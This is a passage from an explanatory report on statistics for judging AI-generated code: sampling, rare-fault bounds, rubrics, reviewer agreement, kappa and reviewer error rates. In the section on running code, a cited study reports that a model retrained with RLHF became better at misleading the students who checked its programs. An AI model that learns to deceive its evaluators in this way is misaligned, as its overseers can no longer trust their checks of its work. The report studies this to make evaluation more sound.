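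Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much luck affects a single score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using three models, two sets of agent software and two randomness settings. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the models' randomness to zero did not remove the variation. An improvement of 2 or 3 points from one run to another may therefore be luck.

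All ten runs used the same 500 tasks, so this variation excludes any that comes from the choice of tasks. Wang makes the same distinction between noise from the model's answers and noise from the choice of questions. Only noise from the answers matters if a company cares only about 29 standard automations that it regenerates every week, but both kinds matter if the 29 are examples of whatever its staff might ask for.

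Methods that correct for clustering need many clusters to be reliable. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with small clustered datasets, the normal interval corrected for clustering contained the true value too rarely. A Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly did much better.

### Faults too rare to appear in the sample

For code that is nearly always right, people care most about the rare failure, and a modest sample will usually contain none. If a share *f* of all programs is faulty, the probability that *n* independent draws are all clean is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The largest plausible *f* is the one that makes this probability 5%:

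*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 50 clean programs it gives 6%, and the exact value is 5.8%. When the creator of Gleam found no major problems in 50 of Giagnorio and colleagues' translated tasks, for example, up to about one task in 17 could still have had one. (The Wilson interval for 50 out of 50 allows a failure rate of 7% because it is two-sided and leaves 2.5% at each end.)

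| Failure rate to exclude | Clean programs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same figure of 299 for tests of harmful model behaviour, and cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand for the formal treatment of the problem. These sample sizes apply only if no program in the sample has a fault. If one does, ruling out a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 programs. Reading even 3,000 programs at five minutes each would take a reviewer 250 hours.

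A sample with no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes checking 2,000 outputs from each model and typically finding no failures. In that case, the rule of three puts a model's failure rate below 0.15%, but it can't show whether fine-tuning on secure samples made failures rarer, because the original model's outputs also contained none.

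*SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that estimates how many records in a collection meet a criterion. When a sample contains no matches, the service reports an upper limit of 2.3/*n* (the 90% version of the rule) or 1%, whichever is larger. It samples without replacement, which makes a sample with no matches slightly less likely than the formula assumes, so the limit is slightly higher than necessary.

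Estimating a rare failure rate takes far more data than setting an upper limit on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size takes about 10 million samples. But they found that failures concentrate on a few inputs. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

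The method starts by sampling the versions evenly, then shifts towards those that have produced failures. To keep the estimate fair, it weights each result by the version's probability under even sampling divided by its probability under the new scheme. If a version is sampled ten times as often as it would be under even sampling, each of its results counts a tenth as much. In the best case this cut the number of model runs by a factor of 156, although other combinations of model and problem gained far less. The problems have known answers, so a computer could mark every attempt.

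### Reading more of the risky programs

A reviewer working by hand can use a simpler version of the same idea, stratified sampling, which divides the programs into groups (strata) and draws a random sample from each. Suppose 1,800 of a company's 2,000 workflows only read data, while the other 200 delete something. A simple random sample of 100 would contain about ten workflows that delete. The reviewer instead reads 50 from each group and finds that 47 of the read-only workflows and 30 of the deleting ones are right.

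Altogether 77 of the 100 are right, but 77% is a poor estimate for the company, because deleting workflows make up half the sample and only a tenth of the population. The reviewer has to weight each group's rate by its share of the population:

0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 60% = 90.6%.

The standard error of a weighted rate is the square root of the sum of *W*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the groups, where *W* is a group's share of the population, *p* is its rate and *n* is its sample size. Here the 95% margin is 6.1 points. A simple random sample of 100 would have given a margin of 5.7 points, and a stratified sample of 90 and 10, in proportion to the groups, would have given 5.4.

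Reading 50 from each group therefore makes the overall rate somewhat less precise, but it tells the reviewer much more about the workflows that can do lasting damage. The Wilson interval for their correctness rate is 46% to 72%, whereas 6 right out of 10 would give 31% to 83%. If the company mainly wants to know whether the deleting workflows can run unattended, reading 50 from each group is the better choice.

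Weights work only if the evaluator selects at random within each group and knows each group's size. Evaluators often know the sizes, because a program can sort workflows by the actions they contain even though it can't check whether the workflows are right.

### Samples that are not random

Few software engineering studies draw random samples. In *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, Baltes and Ralph (2020) reviewed 120 papers published between 2014 and 2019 in four leading journals and conferences. In those papers, researchers selected something to study from existing material 204 times, and only 17 of those selections were random. In 149 cases (73%) they chose items for a purpose, for example because a project was popular, and in 23 (11%) they took what was convenient.

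The median sample size was 22, with a range of 1 to 819,000. For a rate near one half, 22 independent labels give a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Judging the studies by this margin is a little unfair, because the samples included people and whole projects as well as code, and many studies didn't aim to estimate a rate. Some manual evaluations are much larger. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), two people judged 450 model responses, which would give a margin of under 5 points if the responses were independent.

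Baltes and Ralph point out that no sample size can overcome bias in the list from which a researcher samples. Suppose a platform stores only the workflows that users chose to save, and users saved 1,200 of last month's 2,000. If 90% of the saved workflows and 40% of the discarded ones are right, then 70% of all 2,000 are right. A reviewer who samples only the stored workflows will get an estimate near 90%, and reading more of them will narrow the interval around that estimate without bringing it closer to 70%.

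Researchers sometimes treat the sample-size formula as a test of whether a sample is representative. The review of deep learning research that calculated a minimum of 125 papers selected its 128 by applying exclusion criteria, then concluded that they were statistically representative at the 90% level. It also compared the number of papers from each venue with what a stratified sample would have contained, which is some reassurance. But the formula applies to random samples, so meeting the minimum doesn't show that a deliberately selected sample is representative.

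Reviewers can filter a sample without meaning to. A reviewer who reads the 50 most recent workflows may be reading the output of one busy team. Taking every hundredth workflow from a log is usually safe, but not if the log has a regular pattern, such as a backup job that runs at the same point in every cycle. Using a random number generator to pick workflows from a complete list avoids both problems.

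The interval of 38% to 72% for IBM's best model is also calculated as if the 29 prompts were a random sample of the requests that matter. Wrenn and colleagues based the prompts on real requests, but all 29 concern compliance work, and they plan to add other areas such as networking and computing. They also graded only valid workflows that passed a size check. The interval doesn't account for either restriction, so the rate for everything IBM's customers ask for could lie outside it.

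Dropping programs that are hard to judge also filters the sample. Suppose a reviewer labels 41 of 50 programs right and 4 wrong, and can't decide about the other 5. Dropping those 5 gives 41 out of 45, or 91%. The rate for all 50 would be 82% if the five were all wrong and 92% if they were all right, so dropping them gives a figure close to the highest possible.

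## How are labels made, and what does agreement between reviewers show?

The formulas for sample size don't account for labeling errors, but the people who label code may misread it, apply different standards, or not know what the requester wanted. One person's verdict can also be unstable. METR's maintainers, for example, accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their own projects had already merged. With no automatic way to check the labels, evaluators usually have several people label the same programs and measure how often they agree. How strongly that agreement supports the labels depends on how the reviewers worked.

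### Stating the requirement

Two reviewers who read code equally well can disagree because they are answering different questions. One may ask whether the snapshot workflow excludes snapshots tagged "keep", and the other whether it protects every snapshot that colleagues marked. Someone therefore has to write down what counts as right before labeling starts, preferably after asking the requester. For example, the workflow might be required to keep any snapshot with a tag whose key is "keep" in any capitalization, delete all others older than 30 days, and email a report.

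Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, measured how much this step matters. Three of the researchers, all at Google, judged 52 generated patches for five bugs. Every patch made a failing test pass. Each researcher read the bug reports and the correct fixes, then wrote a rubric for each bug listing what a valid fix must do. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

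| Who labelled, and with which rubric | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Three raters, each with their own rubric | 0.31 |
| One rater, compared across two different rubrics | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two raters with the same rubric | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Three new raters, all with improved shared rubrics | 0.66 |

A rater who switched rubrics agreed with their own earlier labels only slightly more than the three raters agreed with one another. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the rubrics. The raters had interpreted the root cause of a bug differently, or had disagreed about whether a patch could include unnecessary changes. The improved rubrics followed a template with the root cause, a checklist of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. There were only five bugs, so the exact figures could easily have been different.

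A shared rubric can also raise agreement by making reviewers enforce the same unnecessary requirement. Shi and colleagues give an example rubric for patches that fix an uninitialized variable. It requires a patch to set the right value and to do so with a particular C++ feature. Reviewers who follow it will all reject a patch that sets the right value another way, so their labels will partly measure conformity to a coding style.

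DevAI, the benchmark of AI development tasks, lists subjective or vague wishes separately from its requirements. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain that they wrote the 365 requirements to be explicit and answerable with yes or no. The wishes are listed as 125 "preferences", such as that a program should handle large images without taking too long.

### Choosing a scale

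A yes-or-no label gives a correctness rate directly, but it treats a program with one small slip like one that does something else entirely. The three-point scale that Huang and colleagues used for generated shell scripts separates the two:

- A script is correct if it serves the same purpose, or achieves the same result, as the developers' script.
- It is almost correct if it needs a minor change to be fully usable.
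- It is incorrect if its purpose or behaviour differs, or if it lacks key functionality.

The middle grade shows how many failures would be easy to fix, but not how much harm they would do until then. The snapshot program would probably count as almost correct, because making one comparison ignore capitals would fix it, yet until then it deletes data that people wanted. An evaluator who wants a correctness rate must decide before labelling whether "almost correct" counts as right. If reviewers grade 100 programs as 60 correct, 25 almost correct and 15 incorrect, the rate is 60% or 85% depending on that decision. For programs that will run unattended, "almost correct" has to count as wrong, which makes the rate 60%.

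Another option is to label separate questions separately. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026), reviewers decided whether each security patch fixed the underlying defect or only suppressed the crash. They flagged unrelated edits separately, so a patch containing them could still count as a proper fix. Shi and colleagues instead asked for a single verdict of valid or invalid, and unnecessary changes caused nine of the 34 disputes in a later round of labelling.

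Whatever the scale, reviewers also need an "uncertain" label. It means that the reviewer lacks a fact, such as how people in the office spell "keep", and the reviewer should note beside the label which fact is missing. "Almost correct" is different because it is a finding about the program. Reviewers who have to choose between right and wrong will guess when they are uncertain, and nobody can later tell those guesses from considered verdicts.

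### What reviewers see

A reviewer needs the request, the stated requirement, the code and enough context to understand it, and it helps to be able to run the program. Wang, Basque and colleagues assigned three reviewers to each of the 161 bugs with at least one patch that had passed every automated check. The reviewers reproduced the crash and worked out its cause before judging the patches. They came from a pool of eight graduate students with security research experience.

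This kind of reading is slow. The paper cites an estimate of 16 minutes per patch. At that speed, labeling each of its 305 patches three times would take 244 hours.

Huang and colleagues showed reviewers a reference solution, which makes the work easier but tempts reviewers to mark any departure from it as a mistake. Wang, Basque and colleagues let reviewers consult the developers' patch but told them not to treat it as the answer, because developers' security fixes often suppress a symptom without fixing the defect.

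Reviewers should not know who or what wrote the code. This mattered particularly in the security study because it compared the researchers' own tool, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex. The reviewers knew the tools only as "tool_a" and "tool_b" until they had finished.

Even with the names hidden, a reviewer who reads dozens of pairs may learn to recognise a tool by its habits, especially if the same letter always stands for the same tool. For example, Kumushi made unrelated edits in 28% of its patches, compared with 22% for Codex. Reassigning the letters for each pair would make the tools harder to recognise.

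Reviewers also shouldn't see one another's labels until they have recorded their own. Each of the three security reviewers labelled every patch alone and wrote a justification. They waited until they had labelled both patches for a bug before saying which was better. The final label was the majority verdict.

### Three experts and 86.5 hours

Zhuge and colleagues had three AI systems, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempt all 55 DevAI tasks. Three of the researchers then independently judged every requirement for every system, about 1,100 verdicts per person. They discussed basic standards beforehand but had few instructions, because the team wanted to capture the bias of an ordinary human evaluation.

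Working alone, the three reviewers took 16.5, 19.5 and 22 hours, or about a minute per verdict. They then spent 9.5 hours together settling their disagreements, which added 28.5 hours of labour and brought the total to 86.5. The paper estimates the cost at about $1,300, assuming an AI expert can be hired for $15 an hour. At $100 an hour, it would be $8,650.

Any two of the reviewers disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, depending on the pair and the system. They later described how they had judged the code, and their different methods explain some of the disagreement. One reviewer accepted code if it ran and did the job, and worked out how to start it when the system hadn't provided a way. Another judged by eye without running anything, and held systems to the exact wording of a requirement but was lenient where the wording was vague.

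The researchers used the verdicts from the joint sessions as the reference, and counted each departure from it as an error.

| Reviewer | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38bb | 7.4% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| 231a | 7.9% | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| cn9o | 16.7% | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| Majority vote of the three | 4.9% | 6.0% | 5.7% |

Only 38bb, who made the fewest errors on all three systems, described running the code. With three people, this is at most weak evidence that running the code helps.

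These figures also show how the disputes ended, assuming that unanimous verdicts stood, as the paper's description suggests. With three reviewers and yes-or-no labels, every dispute is two against one. It produces one reviewer error if the pair prevails, or two reviewer errors and a majority-vote error if the lone reviewer prevails. The majority vote's error rate is therefore the share of requirements on which a lone reviewer prevailed. Subtracting it from the sum of the three reviewers' error rates gives the share of requirements in dispute: 27% for MetaGPT, 39% for GPT-Pilot and 37% for OpenHands.

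That makes about 380 disputes, which the group settled in an average of a minute and a half each. The group ended up agreeing with the lone reviewer in about 60 of them, or one in six. A majority vote would have got those 60 wrong, judging by the group's later decisions, which is a good argument for discussion when only three people are available.

But the error rates leave out any mistake that all three reviewers made, because a unanimous wrong verdict matches the consensus. The majority's 5% to 6% error rate is the share of its verdicts that discussion overturned, and the share that were wrong could be higher.

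### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement can mislead, because two reviewers who accept nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, whether or not they read the code. The usual correction is the one Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The numerator is how far the reviewers' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. *DiagEval* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives all the counts needed to calculate a chance-corrected score like this. Two test engineers independently checked 662 test cases on software generated by a commercial AI system and marked each as a pass or a failure.

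| | Engineer B: failure | Engineer B: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A: failure | 91 | 24 | 115 |
| Engineer A: pass | 27 | 520 | 547 |
| Total | 118 | 544 | 662 |

They agreed on 91 + 520 = 611 cases, so the observed agreement is 611/662, or 0.923.

For chance agreement, imagine that each engineer handed out the same number of passes and failures but assigned them at random. Engineer A passed 82.6% of the cases and engineer B passed 82.2%, so both would pass a given case with probability 0.826 × 0.822 = 0.679. Both would fail it with probability 0.174 × 0.178 = 0.031. Together that is 0.710, and

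kappa = (0.923 − 0.710) / (1 − 0.710) = 0.734.

The engineers therefore achieved about 73% of the agreement possible beyond chance. They agreed much better about which software worked than about which didn't, a difference that neither 0.923 nor 0.734 shows. In the table, at least one engineer marked 142 cases as failures, and they agreed on only 91 of those, or 64%.

Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply a similar correction to three or more reviewers. Papers often describe all these figures with adjectives that are not much use. For example, Shi and colleagues call a kappa of 0.75 substantial and one of 0.76 moderate.

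### The same agreement with different kappas

Kappa depends on how many of the programs are right as well as on how well the reviewers agree. Suppose two reviewers each label two sets of 100 programs:

| | Set with many wrong programs | Set with few wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Both say right | 45 | 89 |
| Both say wrong | 45 | 1 |
| Only the first reviewer says right | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second reviewer says right | 5 | 5 |
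| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

In the set with few wrong programs, each reviewer accepts 94 of the 100 programs. Two people who each accepted 94% at random would both accept a program 88.4% of the time and both reject it 0.4% of the time. They would agree about 89% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement is barely better than chance.

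This is called the prevalence effect, and it can be extreme. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026), two people marked which kinds of information each of 500 reports contained. They agreed 96.6% of the time on whether a report included a summary of the problem, but kappa was close to zero. Nearly every report had a summary, so they had almost no opportunity to agree that one was missing.

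Two studies with equally skilled reviewers can therefore report very different kappas if the share of programs that are right differs. Suppose two reviewers each label 95% of right programs and 95% of wrong programs correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of any set. Their kappa will be 0.81 if half the programs are right, 0.45 if 95% are right, and 0.14 if 99% are right.

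This doesn't mean an evaluator can dismiss a low kappa as an artefact. In the set with few wrong programs, the two reviewers labelled 11 programs wrong between them, but only one of those was labelled wrong by both. Each put the correctness rate at 94%, which may well be about right. But their labels give almost no evidence that either reviewer can recognise a wrong program, which matters a great deal if the labels will decide which workflows are allowed to delete things. The evaluator could test this by having them label a set with more wrong programs.

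In a study by Wang, Basque and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a patch fixed the underlying defect 81% of the time for Codex and 86% for Kumushi, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.62. Reviewers called 75% and 83% of the patches proper fixes. The researchers attribute the kappas to this high prevalence of proper fixes, not to real disagreement.

The arithmetic only partly supports that. If half the patches had been proper fixes, the same raw agreement would have given kappas of 0.62 and 0.72, which is not much higher. When pairs among three reviewers agree 81% of the time, the three are split on more than a quarter of the patches.

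The treatment of abstentions may also have raised the kappas. The calculation covers 161 bugs and treats abstentions as a separate category, but the reviewers had Codex patches to judge for only 153 of those bugs and Kumushi patches for only 152. If the missing patches were counted as abstentions, all three reviewers automatically agreed on them. Without them, both kappas would be a little under 0.5.

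An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by publishing the four-cell table of counts, as Hong and colleagues did. Readers can then calculate whatever they need from it.

### Settling disputes

Each program needs a single label before anyone can compute a rate. With three reviewers, the easiest way to get one is a majority vote. With two, the reviewers usually discuss their disagreements, and a third person decides any they can't resolve, a step called adjudication. Huang and colleagues' two reviewers discussed their disagreements about 350 scripts, and a third researcher decided the 18 that remained.

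Discussion works well if one reviewer has seen something that another missed. After their trial with five bugs, Shi and colleagues had three people label 115 patches for 48 other bugs, now with finished rubrics. The reviewers disagreed on 34 patches, for these reasons:

| Reason for the dispute | Patches |
|---|---|
| A reviewer overlooked a requirement in the rubric | 15 |
| They disagreed about whether to allow unnecessary changes | 9 |
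| The rubric was unclear, incomplete or contradictory | 8 |
| They disagreed about whether the code worked | 2 |

In the 15 cases of oversight, one reviewer could point to the requirement and the others could check it. To settle the 17 disputes about unnecessary changes and unclear rubrics, the group had to choose a rule. After choosing it, the group should add it to the rubric and apply it to all the patches, including those everyone had agreed on. Otherwise the rule affects only the patches the reviewers disagreed about.

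Reviewers can also reach consensus through discussion without any new evidence, because some give way when they are tired, outnumbered or junior. In Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, two annotators classified what had gone wrong in generated repairs. Their kappa was 0.82 for the final patches but only 0.49 for the models' intermediate work, such as extra tests. The annotators, who had three to five years of Java experience, resolved their disagreements face to face with two senior colleagues, one of whom had more than 15 years of experience in software engineering research.

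The senior colleagues may well have been right more often. But with a kappa of 0.49, those meetings decided many of the final labels, and readers can't tell whether a given label changed because of an argument about the code or out of deference.

When their two engineers disagreed, Hong and colleagues instead ran the case again before deciding. The rerun gives the adjudicator information the first two reviewers didn't have, or at least shows which of them misreported what happened.

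Evaluators should measure agreement before reviewers discuss their labels, and keep the original labels. After the discussion everyone agrees by definition, so kappa would be meaningless. Keeping the original labels also lets readers see how many verdicts changed and in which direction.

### Leaving out the disputed programs

Evaluators sometimes drop the programs on which reviewers disagreed from their results, because unanimous labels are probably more reliable. But the disputed programs are also the difficult ones, so dropping them makes almost any method look better.

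Shi and colleagues' reviewers were unanimous on 81 of the 115 patches and settled the other 34 by discussion. The researchers then tested an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same rubrics. They published its results for the 81 unanimous patches and for all 115, and subtracting one from the other gives the results for the 34 disputed patches.

| | Unanimous | Disputed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
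| Patches | 81 | 34 | 115 |
| Valid, according to the reviewers | 35 (43%) | 9 (26%) | 44 (38%) |
| Judge gave the same verdict as the reviewers | 71 (88%) | 19 (56%) | 90 (78%) |
| Judge's kappa with the reviewers | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

The judge did little better than chance on the disputed patches, accepting 14 of the 25 that the reviewers finally ruled invalid. Anyone who saw only the 0.75 would expect far too much of the judge, because in practice nobody would remove the hard patches first.

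Leaving out the disputed patches also makes the tool that wrote them look better. Overall, 38% of its patches are valid, but the figure rises to 43% among patches on which reviewers agreed unanimously, because only about a quarter of the disputed patches turned out to be valid.

Some of the judge's 15 apparent mistakes on the disputed patches may be the reviewers' own, because the labels for those patches came out of discussion and are less certain than the rest. The judge also erred on 10 of the 81 patches on which the reviewers were unanimous, and those errors are harder to attribute to the reviewers. Shi and colleagues published both figures, so readers can interpret them separately. If three reviewers with a detailed rubric split on 30% of patches, a yes-or-no correctness rate for those patches depends heavily on how the disputes were settled.

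### Shared blind spots

Agreement shows that reviewers apply the same standard in the same way, but the standard can be wrong, or the reviewers can all be missing the same fact. Engineers who have never seen the office's tags could all approve the snapshot program, and discussing it wouldn't help. Asking the administrator, or listing the tags in use, would settle the matter in a few minutes.

Adding reviewers makes the majority label more accurate only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. If three reviewers each mislabel 10% of programs independently, their majority verdict is wrong on 2.8%. If they all mislabel the same 10%, the majority is wrong on 10%, even though the reviewers never disagree.

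Reviewers with similar backgrounds are more likely to share mistakes, and evaluators often recruit from a narrow group. Everyone who labelled DevAI's requirements was an author of its paper, and the same was true of the 115 patches. A more varied panel might agree less and still give better labels. To find out how often reviewers are wrong, an evaluator has to give them some programs whose correctness is already known.

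Reviewers can end up sharing a language model's mistakes if it suggests the labels. Labelling goes faster when a model suggests a verdict and the reviewer only confirms or changes it, but people tend to stay close to a suggestion, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose 80 of 100 programs are right and 20 are wrong, and a model suggests "right" for the 80 and for 10 of the wrong ones. If two reviewers accept every suggestion, they will agree on all 100 programs, with a kappa of 1, but they will report a correctness rate of 90% when the true rate is 80%.

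Anchoring can happen earlier, when the requirements are drafted. Shi and colleagues had Gemini draft a rubric for each of 50 bugs, which people then corrected. They changed 44 of the drafts, so they did not simply approve them all. In 31 rubrics they removed demands that a correct fix didn't need to meet, and in 10 they loosened requirements that fitted only the developers' own fix.

But they deleted material from 39 rubrics and added to only three. The researchers conclude that the drafts were wordy rather than incomplete. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if editors notice a bad requirement more easily than a missing one. Having someone write a few rubrics without seeing the drafts would help distinguish the two explanations. The answer also matters for the judge's score, because the reviewers and the judge used the same rubrics, and a missing requirement could lead both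 to accept the same bad patch.

The simplest protection is to have reviewers record a verdict before they see any suggestion. Shi and colleagues hid the judge's output from their reviewers, and OpenAI took a similar precaution in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An evaluator who can't do that for every program can withhold the suggestions for a random subset. If reviewers accept 90% of the programs that come with a suggestion and 80% of those that don't, and the gap is larger than sampling error would explain, the suggestions are changing the labels.

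## How often are reviewers wrong, and what does that do to the estimate?

Human reviewers missed a large share of the faults in most experiments that tested them on generated code whose correctness the researchers already knew. An evaluator who knows the reviewers' error rates can calculate how much those errors distort a measured correctness rate, and can sometimes correct for the distortion.

### Assertions that misled programmers

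An assertion is a line of code that stops a program with an error if a stated condition is false. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant reviewed ten items, each consisting of a short function, a description of what it does, and an LLM-written assertion about its result. They had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the assertion described its behaviour accurately. The items came from 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion.

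Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions (their sensitivity) but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones (their specificity), about the share they would have rejected by tossing a coin. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Programming experience, skill in Python and practice in writing assertions made no detectable difference to accuracy.

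The function `common` returns the distinct values that two lists, `l1` and `l2`, have in common, in sorted order. With `ret` standing for its result, the incorrect assertion was:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The condition `ret.count(value) == 1` counts how often a value occurs in the result, where each value occurs only once, so it doesn't guard against duplicates as it appears to. If `l1` is [1, 1, 2] and `l2` is [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion builds the list [1, 1], finds that the two differ, and reports an error. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion rejected it. Trying it on the two examples in the function's description wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because neither example repeats a value in the first list.

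Kaufman and Murali give separate results for five functions. If verdicts were unrelated to the truth, the two percentages for a function would add up to 100, so the last column shows how much information the verdicts contained.

| Function | Rejected the incorrect assertion | Accepted the correct assertion | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `common` | 10.0% | 92.3% | 2.3 |
| `has_close_elements` | 17.6% | 76.9% | −5.5 |
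| `match_parens` | 82.4% | 18.2% | 0.6 |
| `any_int` | 75.0% | 82.4% | 57.4 |
| `choose_num` | 60.0% | 61.1% | 21.1 |
| All 26 functions | 49.0% | 73.9% | 22.9 |

Nearly everyone accepted both assertions for `common`, and most people rejected both for `match_parens`. For the top three functions, the verdicts barely indicated which assertion was right. The researchers picked those three because they had the largest gaps between the two percentages, and only about 14 people judged each assertion, so the other functions are probably less extreme.

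Some items also came with a comment explaining the assertion. Accurate comments didn't improve people's accuracy. When comments left out part of what the assertion required, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% when there was no comment, and their confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant relative to accurate comments, but not relative to no comment.

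These error rates may not apply to reviewers of whole programs. The participants judged one-line assertions about a function they could trust, whereas a reviewer of generated code has no trusted version to compare it with. But a whole program also gives a reviewer more information, and some faults are obvious when it runs. Half of the assertions were wrong by design, and all of them came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

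Developers nevertheless rely on this kind of judgement. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 55.2% considered their own reasoning through critical cases sufficient evidence for approving an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a change written by a person.

### Does running the code help?

Four older experiments let people run generated code while they looked for faults:

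- Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had students judge programs for algorithmic puzzles. The students could also write their own tests.
- In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), participants looked for the one correct program among five suggestions.
- In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), participants used an AI assistant's suggestions to complete two small tasks. The researchers recorded whether they judged the suggestions accurately.
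- McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to review code in which other contractors had planted bugs.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Time per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 students | Up to 10 minutes | Rejected 70% of one model's wrong programs, and 52% after the model was retrained |
| *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* | 15 engineers, researchers and doctoral students | Up to 15 minutes | Right 40% of the time |
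| *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* | 9 people using ordinary tools | Up to 10 minutes | Judged the suggestions accurately in 12 of 18 attempts |
| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience | Median of 50 minutes | Caught substantially fewer planted bugs than LLM critics did |

Running a program reveals a fault only if the input triggers it. In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs. In the live programming study, three people accepted a program that broke ties in the wrong order. One of them never ran it, and the other two tried a single suggestion on the input provided. One also relied on a code comment describing the tie-breaking as alphabetical.

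Better tools may help people look in the right place. Eight other participants in that study used an editor that showed each variable's value as the program ran, and none of them misjudged a suggestion in 16 attempts. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Asking people about a program's behaviour instead of its code had a clearer effect. In the test-driven study, some participants first saw two generated tests and said whether a correct program should pass each one. The tool discarded every suggestion that contradicted their answers. The success rate rose from 40% to 84%, partly because fewer wrong programs were left to choose from. When participants had to supply the expected output themselves, the success rate was 64%, which was not significantly better than with no tests.

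McAleese and colleagues attribute the bugs that contractors missed mainly to their writing fewer comments than the models. They also cite gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and the difficulty of the bugs. Automated reviewers have since improved. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best one caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before a change was merged and 64.2% of those found afterwards.

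More recent experiments with working engineers don't report detection rates. For example, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code, three with planted bugs. Some engineers left no comments even on the faulty code, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

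### What mistakes do to a measured rate

Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.49 reads 100 programs, of which 90 are right. The reviewer accepts about 67 of the 90 right programs and 5 of the 10 wrong ones, and reports a correctness rate of 72%. In general,

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

| True rate | Observed rate |
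|---|---|
| 100% | 74% |
| 90% | 72% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 0% | 51% |

Rejecting correct programs lowers the estimated success rate and accepting wrong ones raises it, so the two kinds of mistake partly cancel. With these error rates, they cancel exactly when the true success rate is 66%. The reviewer's estimate is too low when the true rate is above 66% and too high when it is below.

This reviewer's errors compress true rates of 0% to 100% into a range of 51% to 74%, which also shrinks the differences between models. A model that is right 90% of the time looks only 7 points better than one that is right 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an evaluator needs 29 programs from each model with perfect labels, but about 710 with this reviewer's labels.

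Reading more programs doesn't correct for reviewer error, just as it doesn't correct for a biased sample. If the true rate is 90%, the 95% interval is about 63% to 81% with 100 programs and 71% to 73% with 10,000, and neither interval contains the true rate.

### The correction and its price

An evaluator who knows the reviewer's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

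Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening, and researchers now apply it to LLM judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) is one example. An observed rate of 71.7% gives a corrected rate of (0.717 − 0.51)/0.23, or 90%.

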